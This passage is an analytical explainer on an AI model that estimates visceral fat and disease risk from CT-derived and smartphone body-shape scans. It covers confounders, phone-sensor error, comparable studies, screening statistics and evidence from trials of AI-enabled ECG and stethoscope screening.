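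Using real diagnoses probably strengthens this effect. Doctors find osteoporosis mainly in people they test for it, and they test older women most often. A man of 50 with fragile bones may have no diagnosis and so count as healthy. The network's measured accuracy therefore depends partly on how well it identifies the people doctors tend to test, as well as those who have the disease.

Together, the two explanations resolve the apparent conflict. They also make the 83.6% less impressive, because a model given the patient's actual age and sex might do just as well without any shape measurements.

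### What shape adds to simple measures

For each disease, researchers should compare a model that uses age, sex, BMI and waist size with one that also uses the 165 measurements, and test both on the same patients. Hall reports a comparison with demographics for predicting fat, but not for predicting any disease. Chaudhry and colleagues compared their networks only with a baseline that uses no information about the patient.

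Pyrros's team already has most of the data it needs. One of the slice circumferences is close to a waist measurement, and Chaudhry's version of the data includes age and sex. The medical records may contain the height and weight needed to calculate BMI.

In the Chicago study by Lagari and colleagues, demographics alone reached 74.4% for existing diabetes, higher than the 72% from body shape. The patients and records were different, so body shape may not be a worse predictor, but the 72% is no evidence that a 3D scan works better than a few demographic questions.

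Clues about a patient's sex can raise a network's AUROC. In Chaudhry's paper, the network for past heart attacks had an AUROC of 73.2% in all patients, but only 72.4% among men and 69.9% among women. The overall figure is higher than both, probably because heart attacks are more common in men and the network can often tell the sexes apart, which helps it rank men who have had heart attacks above healthy women.

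### Differences by sex, age and ethnic group

The model was slightly more accurate in women than in men and in younger adults than in older ones. RSNA says accuracy remained high in every group but gives no figures.

Phelan suggests that the model may do better in women because they made up 57% of the patients. This is unlikely to be the main reason. If men had 43% of the scans, the network still learned from roughly 10,000 scans of men. Chaudhry's networks also had more women to learn from, but they did not consistently favour them:

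| Condition | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy calcification of the aorta | 85.8% | 83.8% |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 80.2% | 74.0% |
| Type 2 diabetes | 74.0% | 74.3% |
| Death | 83.1% | 84.4% |
| Diabetes with chronic complications | 77.3% | 82.4% |

The margins of error for men and women overlap in every row, so chance could explain much of the difference. Biology may also contribute, since men and women get some diseases at different ages.

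The results by age are more informative, because age can help the network less when everyone in a group is about the same age. Good accuracy among older adults would suggest that the network does more than tell old from young. But a group such as "over 60" still includes people whose ages differ by 30 years, and it is unclear which outcomes the team compared. Scores for each disease in narrow age bands would be better evidence.

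The team has not reported results by ethnic group. This is an important gap because people of South or East Asian descent tend to have more visceral fat than white people with the same waist size, and Black people tend to have less. A full body outline may capture some of these differences, but probably not all.

Suppose Asian patients have 20% more visceral fat than white patients with the same body outline. A network trained mostly on white patients would then estimate about 100 square centimetres for an Asian patient who has 120. The AUROC among Asian patients could still be excellent, so the problem would show only in the average error within each group.

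The chest X-ray network had a similar problem with Asian patients at high risk of diabetes. It was trained mostly on data from white patients at Duly Health and Care, and the body-shape scans probably come from a similar population. The Stanford data may allow a first check, since PYCAD mentions that the Merlin release includes demographic information.

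## Replacing the CT outline with a phone scan

The published results all come from outlines made by CT scanners. A phone test would have to get much the same measurements from a person standing in a clinic or a bedroom. The smartphone prototype that Pyrros's team built captures and analyzes a 3D scan of the abdomen in a fraction of a second, according to *AI model predicts disease risk from just the body shape*. The team has not named the phone or the type of sensor, or published results from scanning people with the prototype.

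The scan is so fast that a person has almost no time to sway. But a phone in one position captures only the side of the body facing it, so the prototype probably has to work without data from the back.

### How a phone measures depth

Phones with 3D sensors mostly use one of two methods. Some project a pattern of infrared dots and photograph it with a camera a few centimetres from the projector. The closer the surface is, the further each dot shifts sideways in the picture. If b is the distance between projector and camera, f the camera's focal length in pixels and d the shift in pixels, the distance to the surface is

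z = f × b / d.

A small error in d causes an error in z about z² / (f × b) times as large. If b is 3 centimetres, f is 600 pixels and the software locates each dot to within a tenth of a pixel, the distance is off by up to 1.4 millimetres at half a metre and 5.6 millimetres at one metre. Doubling the distance quadruples the error, so it helps to hold the phone close.

Holding the phone closer hides slightly more of the body's sides. If the abdomen were a cylinder 30 centimetres across and the phone were 60 centimetres from its centre, the sensor would capture 42% of the circumference. The outermost captured points would be 29 centimetres apart, so the measured width would be a centimetre too small. At twice the distance, the sensor would capture 46%, and at any distance it would capture less than half.

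Other phones use lidar, which times how long light takes to reach a surface and return. The round trip to a surface one metre away takes 6.7 nanoseconds, and moving the surface by one centimetre changes that by only 0.067 nanoseconds. Phone lidar often has errors of around a centimetre, which are acceptable for measuring a room but rather large for an abdomen.

A scan contains thousands of points, so errors in single points partly cancel out. The exception is circumference, which they increase because a rough outline is longer than a smooth one. Suppose the sensor records a point every 5 millimetres, and the points lie alternately 1 millimetre too far out and 1 millimetre too far in. Each step between points is then √(5² + 2²), or 5.39 millimetres long, and a waist of 92.4 centimetres measures 99.5. Software can prevent most of this error by smoothing the surface first.

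Smoothing does not correct errors of scale. If a sensor overestimates every length by 2%, the width, depth and circumference of each slice will be 2% too large, and its area will be about 4% too large.

### What else differs from a CT scan

During an abdominal CT scan, patients usually lie on their backs with their arms above their heads and hold their breath when told to. Someone being scanned with a phone would probably stand with their arms down and breathe normally.

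| Difference | Likely effect on the slices |
|---|---|
| Standing | The abdomen sags forwards and down, so the lower slices get deeper, and the table no longer flattens the back |
| Breathing | The front of the abdomen moves in and out, which changes depth more than width |
| Lowered arms | The ribs drop and the upper abdomen gets rounder; arms that touch the body can merge with it and add to its width |
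| Clothing | Fabric enlarges every slice, and a tight waistband makes a dent with a bulge above it |
| No back surface | Software has to estimate depth and circumference |
| Sensor noise | A rough surface makes the circumference too long |

Breathing may be one of the more troublesome sources of error. Take the ellipse from the earlier example, 36 centimetres wide and 22 deep. If a breath pushes the front out by 1 centimetre, the circumference grows by only 1.4 centimetres, but the area grows by 28 square centimetres. A network would also learn to associate extra depth with visceral fat. The same person could therefore get a higher estimate after breathing in and a lower one after pulling in their stomach, as many people do when they are photographed.

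Clothing is easier to control. Fabric 3 millimetres thick adds 6 millimetres each to the measured width and depth, and about 1.9 centimetres to the circumference. If everyone wore the same thin shirt, software could subtract a fixed amount, but it couldn't do that for a loose sweater.

### What the simulations can show

Pyrros's team has simulated two of these differences. Using only the front of the body reduced accuracy very little, and it made no difference whether the patient stood or lay down. The team has given no figures for either result and has not explained how it ran the simulations.

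The front-only result is believable because the spine and the scanner table limit how much the back can vary, so most of the differences between patients should be at the front. The network that located 41 organs and bones from a depth image also used only a front view. But the simulation could have been easier than the real task. In a CT scan the patient's back rests on a table, so the height of the front surface above the table is almost the same as the thickness of the body. If the team deleted the back of each mesh but left the front where it was in the scanner, the network could still have inferred the thickness from that height. A phone can measure the distance to the belly but not the distance from the belly to the back, unless the person stands against a wall.

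The result for posture is harder to interpret. The team's patients were lying down when they were scanned, so it must have reshaped their meshes to imitate standing. Suppose it changed each outline X by a fixed rule g that software could run in reverse, then trained the network again on the new outlines. No information would be lost, because

E[Y | g(X)] = E[Y | X],

and the network could reach the same accuracy as before. Real bodies don't follow a fixed rule. How far an abdomen sags depends on the strength of its muscles, the looseness of the skin and the kind of fat inside, and an outline made lying down doesn't fully reveal these. If the team instead kept the original network and used realistic changes in shape, the result would be much more impressive.

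Simulations are an easy way to find out which problems matter most. The team could wrap its meshes in 3 millimetres of virtual fabric, move the front of the body out by a centimetre or add sensor noise, and see how much the estimates change. It could also train the network on meshes altered in these ways to make it less sensitive to such changes. But a simulation includes only the problems researchers think of, at the size they assume.

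### Google's PhotoScan

Zhou and colleagues faced a similar problem, because they pretrained PhotoScan on outlines from MRI scans and then used it on photographs. Software traced the body's outer contour on each MRI slice of 35,323 UK Biobank participants and stacked the contours into a 3D surface. It then drew this surface from several virtual camera positions, with varied rotation and lighting, and combined a front and a side view into one 300-by-300-pixel picture. They trained a neural network to estimate body fat percentage from these pictures and each person's sex, height and weight, using DXA measurements as the correct values. Its average error was 2.01 percentage points on participants not used in training.

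The team next made real photographs look like the computer-drawn pictures. Another program located the person's joints and separated the body from the background. The team cropped each photograph in the same way as the MRI pictures, removed the colour and combined a front and a side view. It then continued the network's training, or fine-tuned it, on photographs and DXA scans of 677 newly recruited people. Random shifts, mirror images and blanked-out patches kept the network from relying on exact framing. The team also recruited some participants as difficult cases, including muscular people and people in different types of clothes.

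The table compares PhotoScan's average error with that of other methods, in percentage points of body fat. The second test used 132 people who were not in the training data. The smartwatch measures the body's electrical resistance.

| Method | 677 people | 132 people |
|---|---|---|
| Age, sex, height and weight | 3.44 | 3.39 |
| Smartwatch | 2.91 | 2.66 |
| PhotoScan | 2.15 | 2.13 |
| PhotoScan and smartwatch | 1.98 | 2.03 |

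PhotoScan did as well on the new people as on the first group, which is the best evidence so far that a model can learn from a scanner's outlines and then work with a phone. However, PhotoScan was also fine-tuned on real photographs, and Pyrros's team has not reported doing anything similar. PhotoScan also needs height and weight, partly because a photograph doesn't show a person's size, which a 3D sensor measures directly.

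The phone's position and the person's pose had little effect on accuracy. The average error was 2.14 points with the phone on the floor and 2.26 with it on a table. It was 2.15 when people held their arms away from their sides and 2.24 when they stood relaxed. The error was higher for Black participants (2.85) than for white participants (2.21), but only 11 Black people took part in this comparison.

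PhotoScan was much less successful at showing where the fat was. Zhou and colleagues also trained it to estimate the ratio of visceral to subcutaneous fat area. In the new group, its estimates had a correlation with the DXA ratio of 0.64 in men and only 0.34 in women, so they explained at most 41% of the variation in men and 12% in women. Among the 677, estimates from age, sex, height and weight had a smaller average error for women than PhotoScan's (0.067 compared with 0.078).

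In both sexes, Klarqvist's MRI silhouettes explained about half of the variation in a similar ratio. DXA may partly explain the difference, because it can only estimate visceral fat, and errors in the reference lower the correlation. Even so, body shape should have its biggest advantage over a scale in estimating this ratio, and the phone scan provided very little of that advantage for women.

### Does PhotoScan help to find insulin resistance?

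In people with insulin resistance, the body responds weakly to insulin, which often leads to type 2 diabetes. Zhou and colleagues calculated it from a blood sample taken after fasting:

HOMA-IR = insulin (μU/mL) × glucose (mg/dL) / 405.

They counted anyone above 2.9 as resistant. A person with an insulin level of 14 and a glucose level of 100 would score 3.5 and count as resistant, although that glucose level alone is barely above normal.

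The researchers then tested how well different kinds of information identified insulin resistance in the 132 people.

| Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Age, sex and BMI | 69.2% |
| The same plus waist and hip measurements | 73.7% |
| The same three facts plus PhotoScan | 76.0% |
| The same three facts plus DXA | 77.3% |

PhotoScan came close to DXA with a gain of 6.8 points, but using a tape measure instead still gave a gain of 4.5. Only the PhotoScan gain was statistically significant, but the team did not test the two methods against each other. Just 32 of the participants were insulin resistant, so the order of the last three rows could easily change in another group.

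These AUROCs also come from a weaker test than the body fat results. The 132 people were new to PhotoScan, but the researchers used the same group to train and test the insulin resistance model, training it on some people and testing it on others in each round. The participants were at least more like potential users of a screening test than hospital patients are. The study excluded people who had heart failure, uncontrolled diabetes or severe high blood pressure, or who took diabetes medication. All had joined a paid lifestyle program, so they may have been more motivated than most people to follow instructions.

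### The Fenland study and its phone app

*Prediction of total and regional body composition from 3D body shape*, an earlier project published in 2024, shows what can happen without fine-tuning. It used data from the Fenland study of 12,435 adults in Cambridgeshire, England. The participants had DXA scans, which show the body's width but not its depth. The researchers adjusted a standard body model until it matched each person's DXA silhouette, height, waist and hips. A neural network then estimated fat and muscle from height, weight and ten numbers describing the resulting shape.

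The researchers tested the method on 6,102 people at a later visit. Height and weight explained 69.8% of the variation in visceral fat, and adding waist and hip size raised this to 79.2%. Adding the 3D shape to height and weight instead raised it to 80.2%, one percentage point higher. The small difference is not very surprising, because the shape got most of its information about depth from the waist and hip measurements. A 3D sensor could do better because it measures the curve of the belly directly.

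The researchers also tested a phone app, 3D BodyShape, on 119 healthy adults. The app was still a research prototype at the time, according to the University of Cambridge's *Body fat accurately predicted from AI-powered smartphone app*. Participants wore tight clothing and stood 2.5 metres from the phone, which photographed them from the front, the back and both sides. The app built a 3D model of the body from the four photographs, and the researchers gave the model's shape to the network trained on DXA silhouettes.

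The same people also had DXA scans, which can be used to measure how much accuracy was lost by switching to a phone. For visceral fat, the correlation with DXA fell from 0.94 with silhouettes to 0.85 with photographs. The standard deviation of the errors rose from 0.19 to 0.29 kilograms, in a group that averaged only 0.5 kilograms of visceral fat. Some of this loss occurred because the silhouette method used waist and hip sizes that trained staff had measured with a tape, and the phone method did not.

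On average, the app overestimated people's body volume by 5.4 litres, when the true average was 64.4 litres, and their waist size by 2.5 centimetres. For 95% of people, its waist measurement was between 7.4 centimetres too small and 12.4 centimetres too big. If Pyrros's team fed phone scans with errors like these straight into its CT-trained network, the fat estimates could be badly wrong, however well the network works on CT outlines.

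PhotoScan's errors in body fat percentage had a standard deviation of 2.9 points, compared with 5.5 for the Fenland app. The two projects tested different people and used different networks, but fine-tuning on real photographs probably explains much of the gap.

### Phones compared with body scanners

Clinics and gyms can already buy optical scanners that measure the body's surface with depth sensors. *Validation of Smartphone-Based Photogrammetric 3D Body Scanning for Automated Anthropometric Measurements* (Cheng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared one of them, the Fit3D ProScanner, with a phone app called PolyCam. PolyCam uses photogrammetry, which finds the same spots in many overlapping photographs and calculates each spot's position from the different viewing angles. The team scanned 144 pregnant women with both systems at once while a turntable rotated each woman for about 30 seconds.

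After excluding three women whose scans were badly distorted, the team compared 228 pairs of scans. PolyCam's waist measurements were on average 0.8 centimetres smaller than Fit3D's, and the differences had a standard deviation of 1.0 centimetre. Hip measurements were 1.3 centimetres smaller. These results are far better than the Fenland app's, but the method favoured the phone. Photogrammetry doesn't measure an object's true size, so the team rescaled every phone scan to match its paired Fit3D scan. The team also used only the best scan from each visit.

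Most of the surface differed by less than 5 millimetres between the two systems, but errors exceeded 25 millimetres around the breasts, underarms and crotch. Dark clothing may have caused some of these errors, because PolyCam needs visible texture to match spots between photographs. Infrared sensors project their own texture or don't need any, so dark clothing should affect them less.

Hidden surfaces are a problem for every optical method. In tests during pregnancy, even the Fit3D scanner, with three depth cameras and a full rotation, sometimes produced a collapsed surface where the lower abdomen or hips blocked its view. Pregnancy is an unusual case, but an overhanging abdomen could cause the same problem for a phone, so scans might fail most often in the people with the most fat.

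Researchers at the Mayo Clinic trained their model on optical scans from the start, so they didn't need to adapt it from CT. They scanned 1,280 volunteers in a 3D body-volume scanner and gave them questionnaires and blood tests, according to Applied Radiology's *3D Body Volume Scanner Uses AI to Predict Risk of Metabolic Syndrome*. Another 133 people had front and side photographs taken with a phone app. The scanner was originally a tool for designing and sizing clothes, according to Cardiovascular Business' *Better than BMI?*.

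The model detects metabolic syndrome, which doctors usually diagnose when a person has at least three of five signs: a large waist, high blood pressure, high blood sugar, high triglycerides and low HDL cholesterol. A body scanner can measure waist size directly, which makes this condition easier to detect than heart failure. Training on optical scans costs more per person than training on CT outlines, because every volunteer needs a new scan and blood tests.

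### Repeatability and change in one person

People trying to lose visceral fat might want to scan themselves every month. For that purpose, a consistent error does little harm. If a phone always makes a waist 2 centimetres too large, the error cancels out when the person compares two scans. Random errors don't cancel, because each scan adds its own. If repeated scans of an unchanged body have a standard deviation of s, a difference between two scans has to exceed about

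1.96 × √2 × s

before it is likely to be real.

Cheng and colleagues measured s by scanning a rigid mannequin 15 times with PolyCam, from various distances and with varying numbers of photographs. For the waist, s was 6.6 millimetres, so two scans would have to differ by 1.8 centimetres to indicate a real change. For a tape measure, s was only 0.8 millimetres, so a difference of 2.2 millimetres would be enough. Averaging four scans on each occasion would halve the difference needed with the phone to 0.9 centimetres. Real people breathe and shift their weight, so both methods would be less precise on them.

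Large changes are easy to detect. Between the two visits in Cheng's study, the Fit3D scanner measured an average waist increase of 11.7 centimetres, and the phone measured 11.9. But these averages come from more than a hundred pregnant women, and few diets change a waist that much.

The Fenland data provide the best test of changes in fat. The researchers followed 5,733 people for an average of 6.7 years and compared the change estimated from body shape with the change measured by DXA. The correlation was 0.92 for total fat and 0.74 for visceral fat. Body weight was an input, which must have helped with total fat. For visceral fat, 95% of the estimated changes were within about half a kilogram of the DXA result. Participants averaged only 1 kilogram of visceral fat in the region that DXA measured, so someone could lose a quarter of it without a clear change in the estimate.

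These estimates also relied on DXA silhouettes and professional tape measurements. PhotoScan used phones, and its 132 participants came for visits six to seven months apart. But only 10 of them lost at least 3% of their body weight, too few to show whether PhotoScan can track a person's progress.

### The planned comparison with CT

Pyrros's team plans to scan patients with a phone and compare the results with CT measurements of the same people. It has not announced how many patients will take part or when.

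The study will be most useful if it compares three values for each patient: the visceral fat measured on CT, the network's estimate from the CT outline and its estimate from the phone scan. The difference between the two estimates would show how much error the phone adds. Without the estimate from the CT outline, the team couldn't tell whether a wrong estimate came from a poor phone scan or from a body whose shape doesn't indicate how much visceral fat it has. A second phone scan with the patient lying down would separate the effect of posture from that of the sensor and test the simulation directly. Several phone scans in a row would show how repeatable the estimates are.

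A fairly small study could answer these questions. Suppose the two estimates of visceral fat area differ randomly, with a standard deviation of 30 square centimetres. With 100 patients, the average difference would have a standard error of 30 / √100, or 3 square centimetres, so a consistent error of 10 square centimetres would be easy to detect. That study would be far too small to test the disease predictions, because only about 11 of the 100 patients would have heart failure if it were as common as in Chaudhry's dataset.

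The patients would also be people who need a CT scan, and those too ill to stand would probably drop out. Staff would position the phone and check the clothing, which nobody would do for a person at home. If the phone scans need a correction, the team could use some of them to fine-tune the network, as Zhou and colleagues did, but it would have to test the fine-tuned network on other patients.

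## What the predictions would be worth in screening

Most people never have an abdominal CT scan, and those who do usually have one because they are already ill. A phone scan would take less than a second and involve no radiation. In *AI model predicts disease risk from just the body shape*, Pyrros hopes such a scan could reach people who don't get CT scans and find disease before it becomes serious.

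BMI misses some people at risk. *Clinical evaluation and treatment of obesity in women across selected life stages* describes a typical case in which doctors may overlook a woman with too much fat around her waist because her BMI is below the obesity threshold. But Korean doctors also check for a waist of at least 85 centimetres in women or 90 in men, according to the same review. A phone scan therefore has to improve on a tape measure as well as on BMI.

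### How many people would get a false alarm?

To use the model for screening, doctors have to choose a threshold and follow up everyone who scores above it. Suppose 10,000 people take the test and 200 of them (2%) have heart failure that nobody has diagnosed. The AUROC is 80%, about what the study reported for heart failure. Suppose also that the scores of ill and healthy people follow bell curves with the same spread. The distance between the centres of the two curves, in standard deviations, is then

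d = √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC),

where Φ⁻¹(0.8) is 0.84, the number of standard deviations above the average that separates the lower 80% of a bell curve from the upper 20%. This gives a distance of 1.19. A threshold that wrongly flags 10% of healthy people lies 1.28 standard deviations above their average, which is 0.09 above the average for ill people. Slightly fewer than half of the ill people, 46%, score higher than that.

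The model therefore flags about 93 of the 200 people with heart failure and 980 of the 9,800 without it. The positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 93 / (93 + 980), or about 9%. The other 107 people with heart failure get a reassuring result. For someone the model doesn't flag, the chance of having heart failure falls only from 2% to 1.2%.

The next table shows how the positive predictive value depends on the threshold and on how common heart failure is. The last column uses 11.4%, the share of patients with heart failure in Chaudhry's CT dataset.

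| Healthy people flagged | Cases found | PPV if 0.5% are ill | PPV if 2% are ill | PPV if 11.4% are ill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13% | 6% | 21% | 62% |
| 5% | 32% | 3% | 12% | 46% |
| 10% | 46% | 2% | 9% | 37% |
| 20% | 64% | 2% | 6% | 29% |

The AUROC is 80% throughout the table. With the 10% threshold, more than a third of flagged CT patients would have heart failure, but in a group where the disease affects one person in 200, only about one in 44 flagged people would have it. A stricter threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses most cases.

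Real scores don't follow perfect bell curves, but the approximation can be quite good. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) describes a model that detects a weak heart from its electrical activity with an AUROC of 82%. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 2.6% of people without the condition, the model found 26.9% of the cases, close to the 26% that the bell-curve calculation gives.

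Pyrros's model also predicts 13 outcomes at once, which creates more chances for a false alarm. If each outcome's threshold wrongly flagged 10% of people and the errors were unrelated, 75% of people with none of the conditions would get at least one flag (1 − 0.9¹³). The errors probably overlap a lot because all 13 predictions use the same 165 measurements, so the real figure would be lower, though still above 10%. To limit false alarms to 10% of these people even if the errors were unrelated, each threshold could wrongly flag only 0.8%, and the model would then find about 11% of heart failure cases.

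### Why the results may not carry over to the public

Disease in CT patients is often more advanced, as well as more common. Severe heart failure can cause fluid to build up in the abdomen and change its outline, while a person with early heart failure may look no different from before. Screening is meant to find early cases, which the model may rank less well.

Chen and colleagues give the example of another test, a model for detecting a form of cardiac amyloidosis, in which protein deposits stiffen the heart. It detected 80.7% of cases overall but only 68.4% of those in people without symptoms.

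The people without the disease would also be different. Among CT patients, someone without heart failure may have cancer or liver disease, which can also alter the shape of the abdomen. The public includes many fit young people, whom the model can easily rank as lower risk than an older person with heart failure. This could raise the AUROC without making the model better at telling which of two 65-year-olds is ill. It is hard to say whether the AUROC would be higher or lower in the public than in CT patients.

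The effect on calibration, which is whether predicted risks match how often the condition occurs, is easier to foresee. Suppose the model's predictions are correct for CT patients, 11.4% of whom have heart failure, and developers then offer it to a group in which 2% do. If ill people have the same mix of body shapes in both groups, and so do healthy people, the correct odds are

new odds = old odds × (2 / 98) / (11.4 / 88.6) = old odds × 0.159.

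A predicted risk of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The correct odds in the new group are 0.04, a risk of about 4%. A predicted risk of 50% should be about 14%. Without this correction, the app would greatly exaggerate most people's risk.

The correction takes one line of code if only the frequency of the disease differs. If early heart failure also looks different from the advanced kind, the developers need scans and diagnoses from the people who will use the test. Those users may not resemble the general public either, because health apps often appeal to people who already look after themselves.

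### What should a flag lead to?

In 1968 James Wilson and Gunnar Jungner wrote a list of screening criteria for the World Health Organization that health authorities still use. The disease should have an early stage that a test can detect, and there should be an accepted treatment. The health system should be able to examine everyone who tests positive and have an agreed policy on whom to treat, and the cost should be reasonable for the benefit. A phone scan would easily meet another criterion, that people find the test acceptable, but how well it meets the rest depends on the disease.

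Better tests for several of the conditions are already cheap. A cuff measures blood pressure directly, so there is little reason to estimate the risk of high blood pressure from abdominal shape. A blood test can detect diabetes, and blood and urine tests can detect most kidney disease. A phone scan might still persuade people who rarely see a doctor to have these tests, but an AUROC is not evidence that it would.

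Heart failure is harder to check for. Doctors usually start with a blood test for hormones that a strained heart releases, then order an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan of the heart. In the example with 10,000 people, they would have to follow up 1,073 to find 93 cases, or about 11.5 people per case.

Some of those examinations might not give a clear diagnosis. Obesity is especially common in the type of heart failure in which the heart pumps out a normal share of its blood but doesn't fill properly. Body shape may therefore be most useful for detecting this type, but Chen and colleagues point out that it has no single definitive test. Doctors have to combine symptoms, ultrasound findings and blood tests.

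A flag for visceral fat, by contrast, would mostly concern future disease. Suppose 2% of people with a typical amount of visceral fat developed diabetes over the next few years. At the 2.26-fold risk that RSNA reported, about 4.5% of people with high visceral fat would develop it, so more than 95% of the people flagged would not.

#### The Lancet commission on obesity

*Definition and diagnostic criteria of clinical obesity* (2025) is the report of a Lancet commission of 58 experts who tried to settle when obesity counts as an illness. They recommend using BMI to study populations or as a first screening step, but not to judge an individual's health. They say doctors should confirm excess fat in some other way.

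The Lancet Diabetes & Endocrinology's *Global Commission proposes major overhaul of obesity diagnosis* lists ways a doctor can establish that someone has excess fat. The doctor can measure fat directly, for example with a DXA scan, or combine BMI with one body measurement, such as waist size or waist-to-height ratio. Two such measurements are also enough, whatever the person's BMI. If BMI is above 40, the doctor can assume excess fat.

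An accurate phone scan could supply the waist measurement, but it would estimate visceral fat from the body's outline, not measure it directly. An editorial published with the report stressed that the proposals should work wherever doctors use BMI now, according to Diabetes on the Net. A tape measure is enough for the waist measurement. The commission also defines obesity as excess fat "with or without abnormal distribution", so a precise figure for visceral fat would rarely decide the diagnosis.

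The next step is to find out whether the fat is doing harm. The commission calls it clinical obesity if excess fat impairs a person's organs or seriously limits daily activities, and preclinical obesity if the organs still work normally. People with clinical obesity should get treatment, while those with preclinical obesity should get advice and monitoring, and treatment only if their risk is high enough. A body-shape model can't make this distinction, because it can't measure how well an organ works.

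Screening for excess fat could also flag very many people. *The lancet commission obesity categories, excess adiposity, and BMI discordance* applied the commission's criteria to adults in Beijing and found that 41.2% had excess fat. Almost all of them, 37.3% of the whole sample, met the criteria for clinical obesity, including some with a BMI below 24. This supports looking beyond BMI, but doctors would have to examine a very large number of people. Francesco Rubino, who chaired the commission, warned that treating all obesity as a disease could lead to overdiagnosis and unnecessary drugs and surgery. The same could happen if doctors treated everyone with a high visceral fat estimate.

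#### Does treating visceral fat help?

Diet, exercise and weight-loss drugs such as semaglutide can reduce visceral fat, usually along with other fat. There is also good evidence that semaglutide prevents disease in some people. The SELECT trial, published in 2023, gave semaglutide or a placebo to 17,604 adults who had cardiovascular disease and a BMI of at least 27 but no diabetes. Over about three years, 6.5% of those on semaglutide had a heart attack or stroke or died of cardiovascular causes, compared with 8.0% on the placebo.

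Everyone in the trial was already ill, and the researchers did not choose them by their visceral fat. The trial therefore can't show whether the drug would benefit an apparently healthy person with a BMI of 24 and a lot of visceral fat. Such a person could safely be more active and eat better, but doctors advise almost everyone to do that. The scan would be useful only if it led to better treatment or made people more likely to follow the advice.

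### AI that learned from heart ultrasound

Researchers have already tested a similar idea in randomized trials. An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity, and an echocardiogram (a heart ultrasound) can measure the ejection fraction, the share of blood that the heart's main chamber pumps out with each beat. An AI model trained on patients who had both tests can learn to recognize a low ejection fraction from the ECG alone. This is cross-modality training, with the ECG corresponding to the body outline and the echocardiogram to CT.

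*Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021) reports the best-known of these trials, EAGLE. The researchers randomly assigned 120 primary care teams to receive the AI's results or to work as usual. The trial included 22,641 adults who had an ECG as part of their normal care and had no earlier diagnosis of heart failure. The table shows outcomes in the 90 days after the ECG.

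| | With AI results | Usual care |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of low ejection fraction, all patients | 2.1% | 1.6% |
| New diagnosis, patients with a positive AI result | 19.5% | 14.5% |
| Echocardiogram, all patients | 19.2% | 18.2% |
| Echocardiogram, patients with a positive AI result | 49.6% | 38.1% |

The AI results led to about one extra diagnosis per 200 patients, with only slightly more echocardiograms. This is a real but small benefit. Among patients with a positive result, doctors without the AI's help made 14.5 diagnoses per 100 patients, about three quarters as many as doctors with it. Even when doctors knew about a positive result, half of the patients had no echocardiogram within 90 days.

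The AI's flags also don't account for the whole increase. Only 6% of patients had a positive result, and 5 extra diagnoses per 100 of them add up to 0.3 per 100 patients overall. The total increase was 0.5 per 100, so the rest came from patients with a negative result. The remainder could be due to chance, or the trial may have made doctors more alert to the condition in general.

A later trial in Taiwan had similar results. *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* covers 13,631 hospital patients. In the group whose doctors had the AI, 1.5% of patients were newly diagnosed with low ejection fraction, compared with 1.1% in the other group. About 17% of each group had an echocardiogram, so the AI seems to have helped doctors choose the right patients for the test rather than led them to order more tests.

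*Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* (Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) combined these two trials with a third, in 1,195 pregnant or recently pregnant women in Nigeria. Across all three, the AI increased new diagnoses by 36%, or one extra diagnosis for every 204 people screened. The Nigerian result is the least convincing because all the women in the AI group had an echocardiogram at the start, which could have led to more diagnoses by itself.

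Ahmed and colleagues describe the evidence for extra diagnoses as high-certainty in one place and low-certainty in another. The low rating seems more reasonable, because the doctors knew which patients had AI results and the three groups of patients were very different.

They also give a positive predictive value of 19.5% for EAGLE, as if it applied to flagged patients who had an echocardiogram. In the original report, 19.5% is the share of all flagged patients who received a diagnosis. Among those who had an echocardiogram, the share would be about 39% (19.5 / 49.6). The true value for all flagged patients is probably between the two, because doctors tend to order echocardiograms for the patients most likely to have the disease. Even 19.5% is much higher than the 9% in the body-shape example.

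#### A good test that doctors rarely used

A trial of an AI stethoscope in Britain was less successful. The device records heart sounds and a short ECG to look for heart failure and two other heart problems. In *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 205 primary care practices, with more than 1.5 million registered patients, to have the stethoscope or not. Practices with the stethoscope diagnosed heart failure at a 6% lower rate than the others, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

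Imperial BRC's *AI-enabled stethoscopes help diagnose heart conditions in GP surgeries* attributes this result to low use. The stethoscope added steps to appointments and did not work well with the practices' electronic records, so some doctors used it less over time. The practices recorded 12,725 examinations for 701,933 registered patients. Because they used the device on fewer than 2% of their patients, even an excellent test would hardly have changed the total number of diagnoses.

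Imperial BRC adds that patients examined with the stethoscope had nearly twice as many new heart failure diagnoses as other patients. This is much weaker evidence than the main result, because doctors probably used the device on people they already suspected of having heart trouble. An AI stethoscope also has to do better than an ordinary stethoscope and a doctor's own judgement (StatsChat, 2026).

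The same problem occurred in a trial of screening for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, with 23,745 participants in England. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* reports that doctors diagnosed atrial fibrillation or a related condition in 5.63% of the high-risk people in the AI group and 4.93% of those in the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among those in the AI group who took the follow-up test, the figure was 9.41%. But people who accept a test may differ from those who don't, so it is fairer to compare all the high-risk people in both groups. A phone scan would depend even more on people's cooperation, because users would have to arrange the follow-up themselves.

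#### Do extra diagnoses improve health?

Screening can increase diagnoses without improving health. Suppose a man would develop symptoms of heart failure at 67 and die at 70. If screening finds the disease at 62 but treatment doesn't help, he survives eight years after diagnosis instead of three and still dies at 70. Researchers call this apparent gain in survival lead-time bias. Screening can also cause overdiagnosis, which means finding disease that would never have caused trouble. Ahmed and colleagues could not rule out either problem, because the trials lasted at most 18 months and did not measure long-term health.

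Chen and colleagues found no trial in which ECG-based AI led to more treatment for heart failure, fewer hospital stays or longer survival. Such benefits are plausible, since good drugs exist for a low ejection fraction, but several years of trials have produced evidence only about diagnosis.

Pyrros's model would need large trials too. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in diagnoses from p₁ to p₂, each group needs about

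7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

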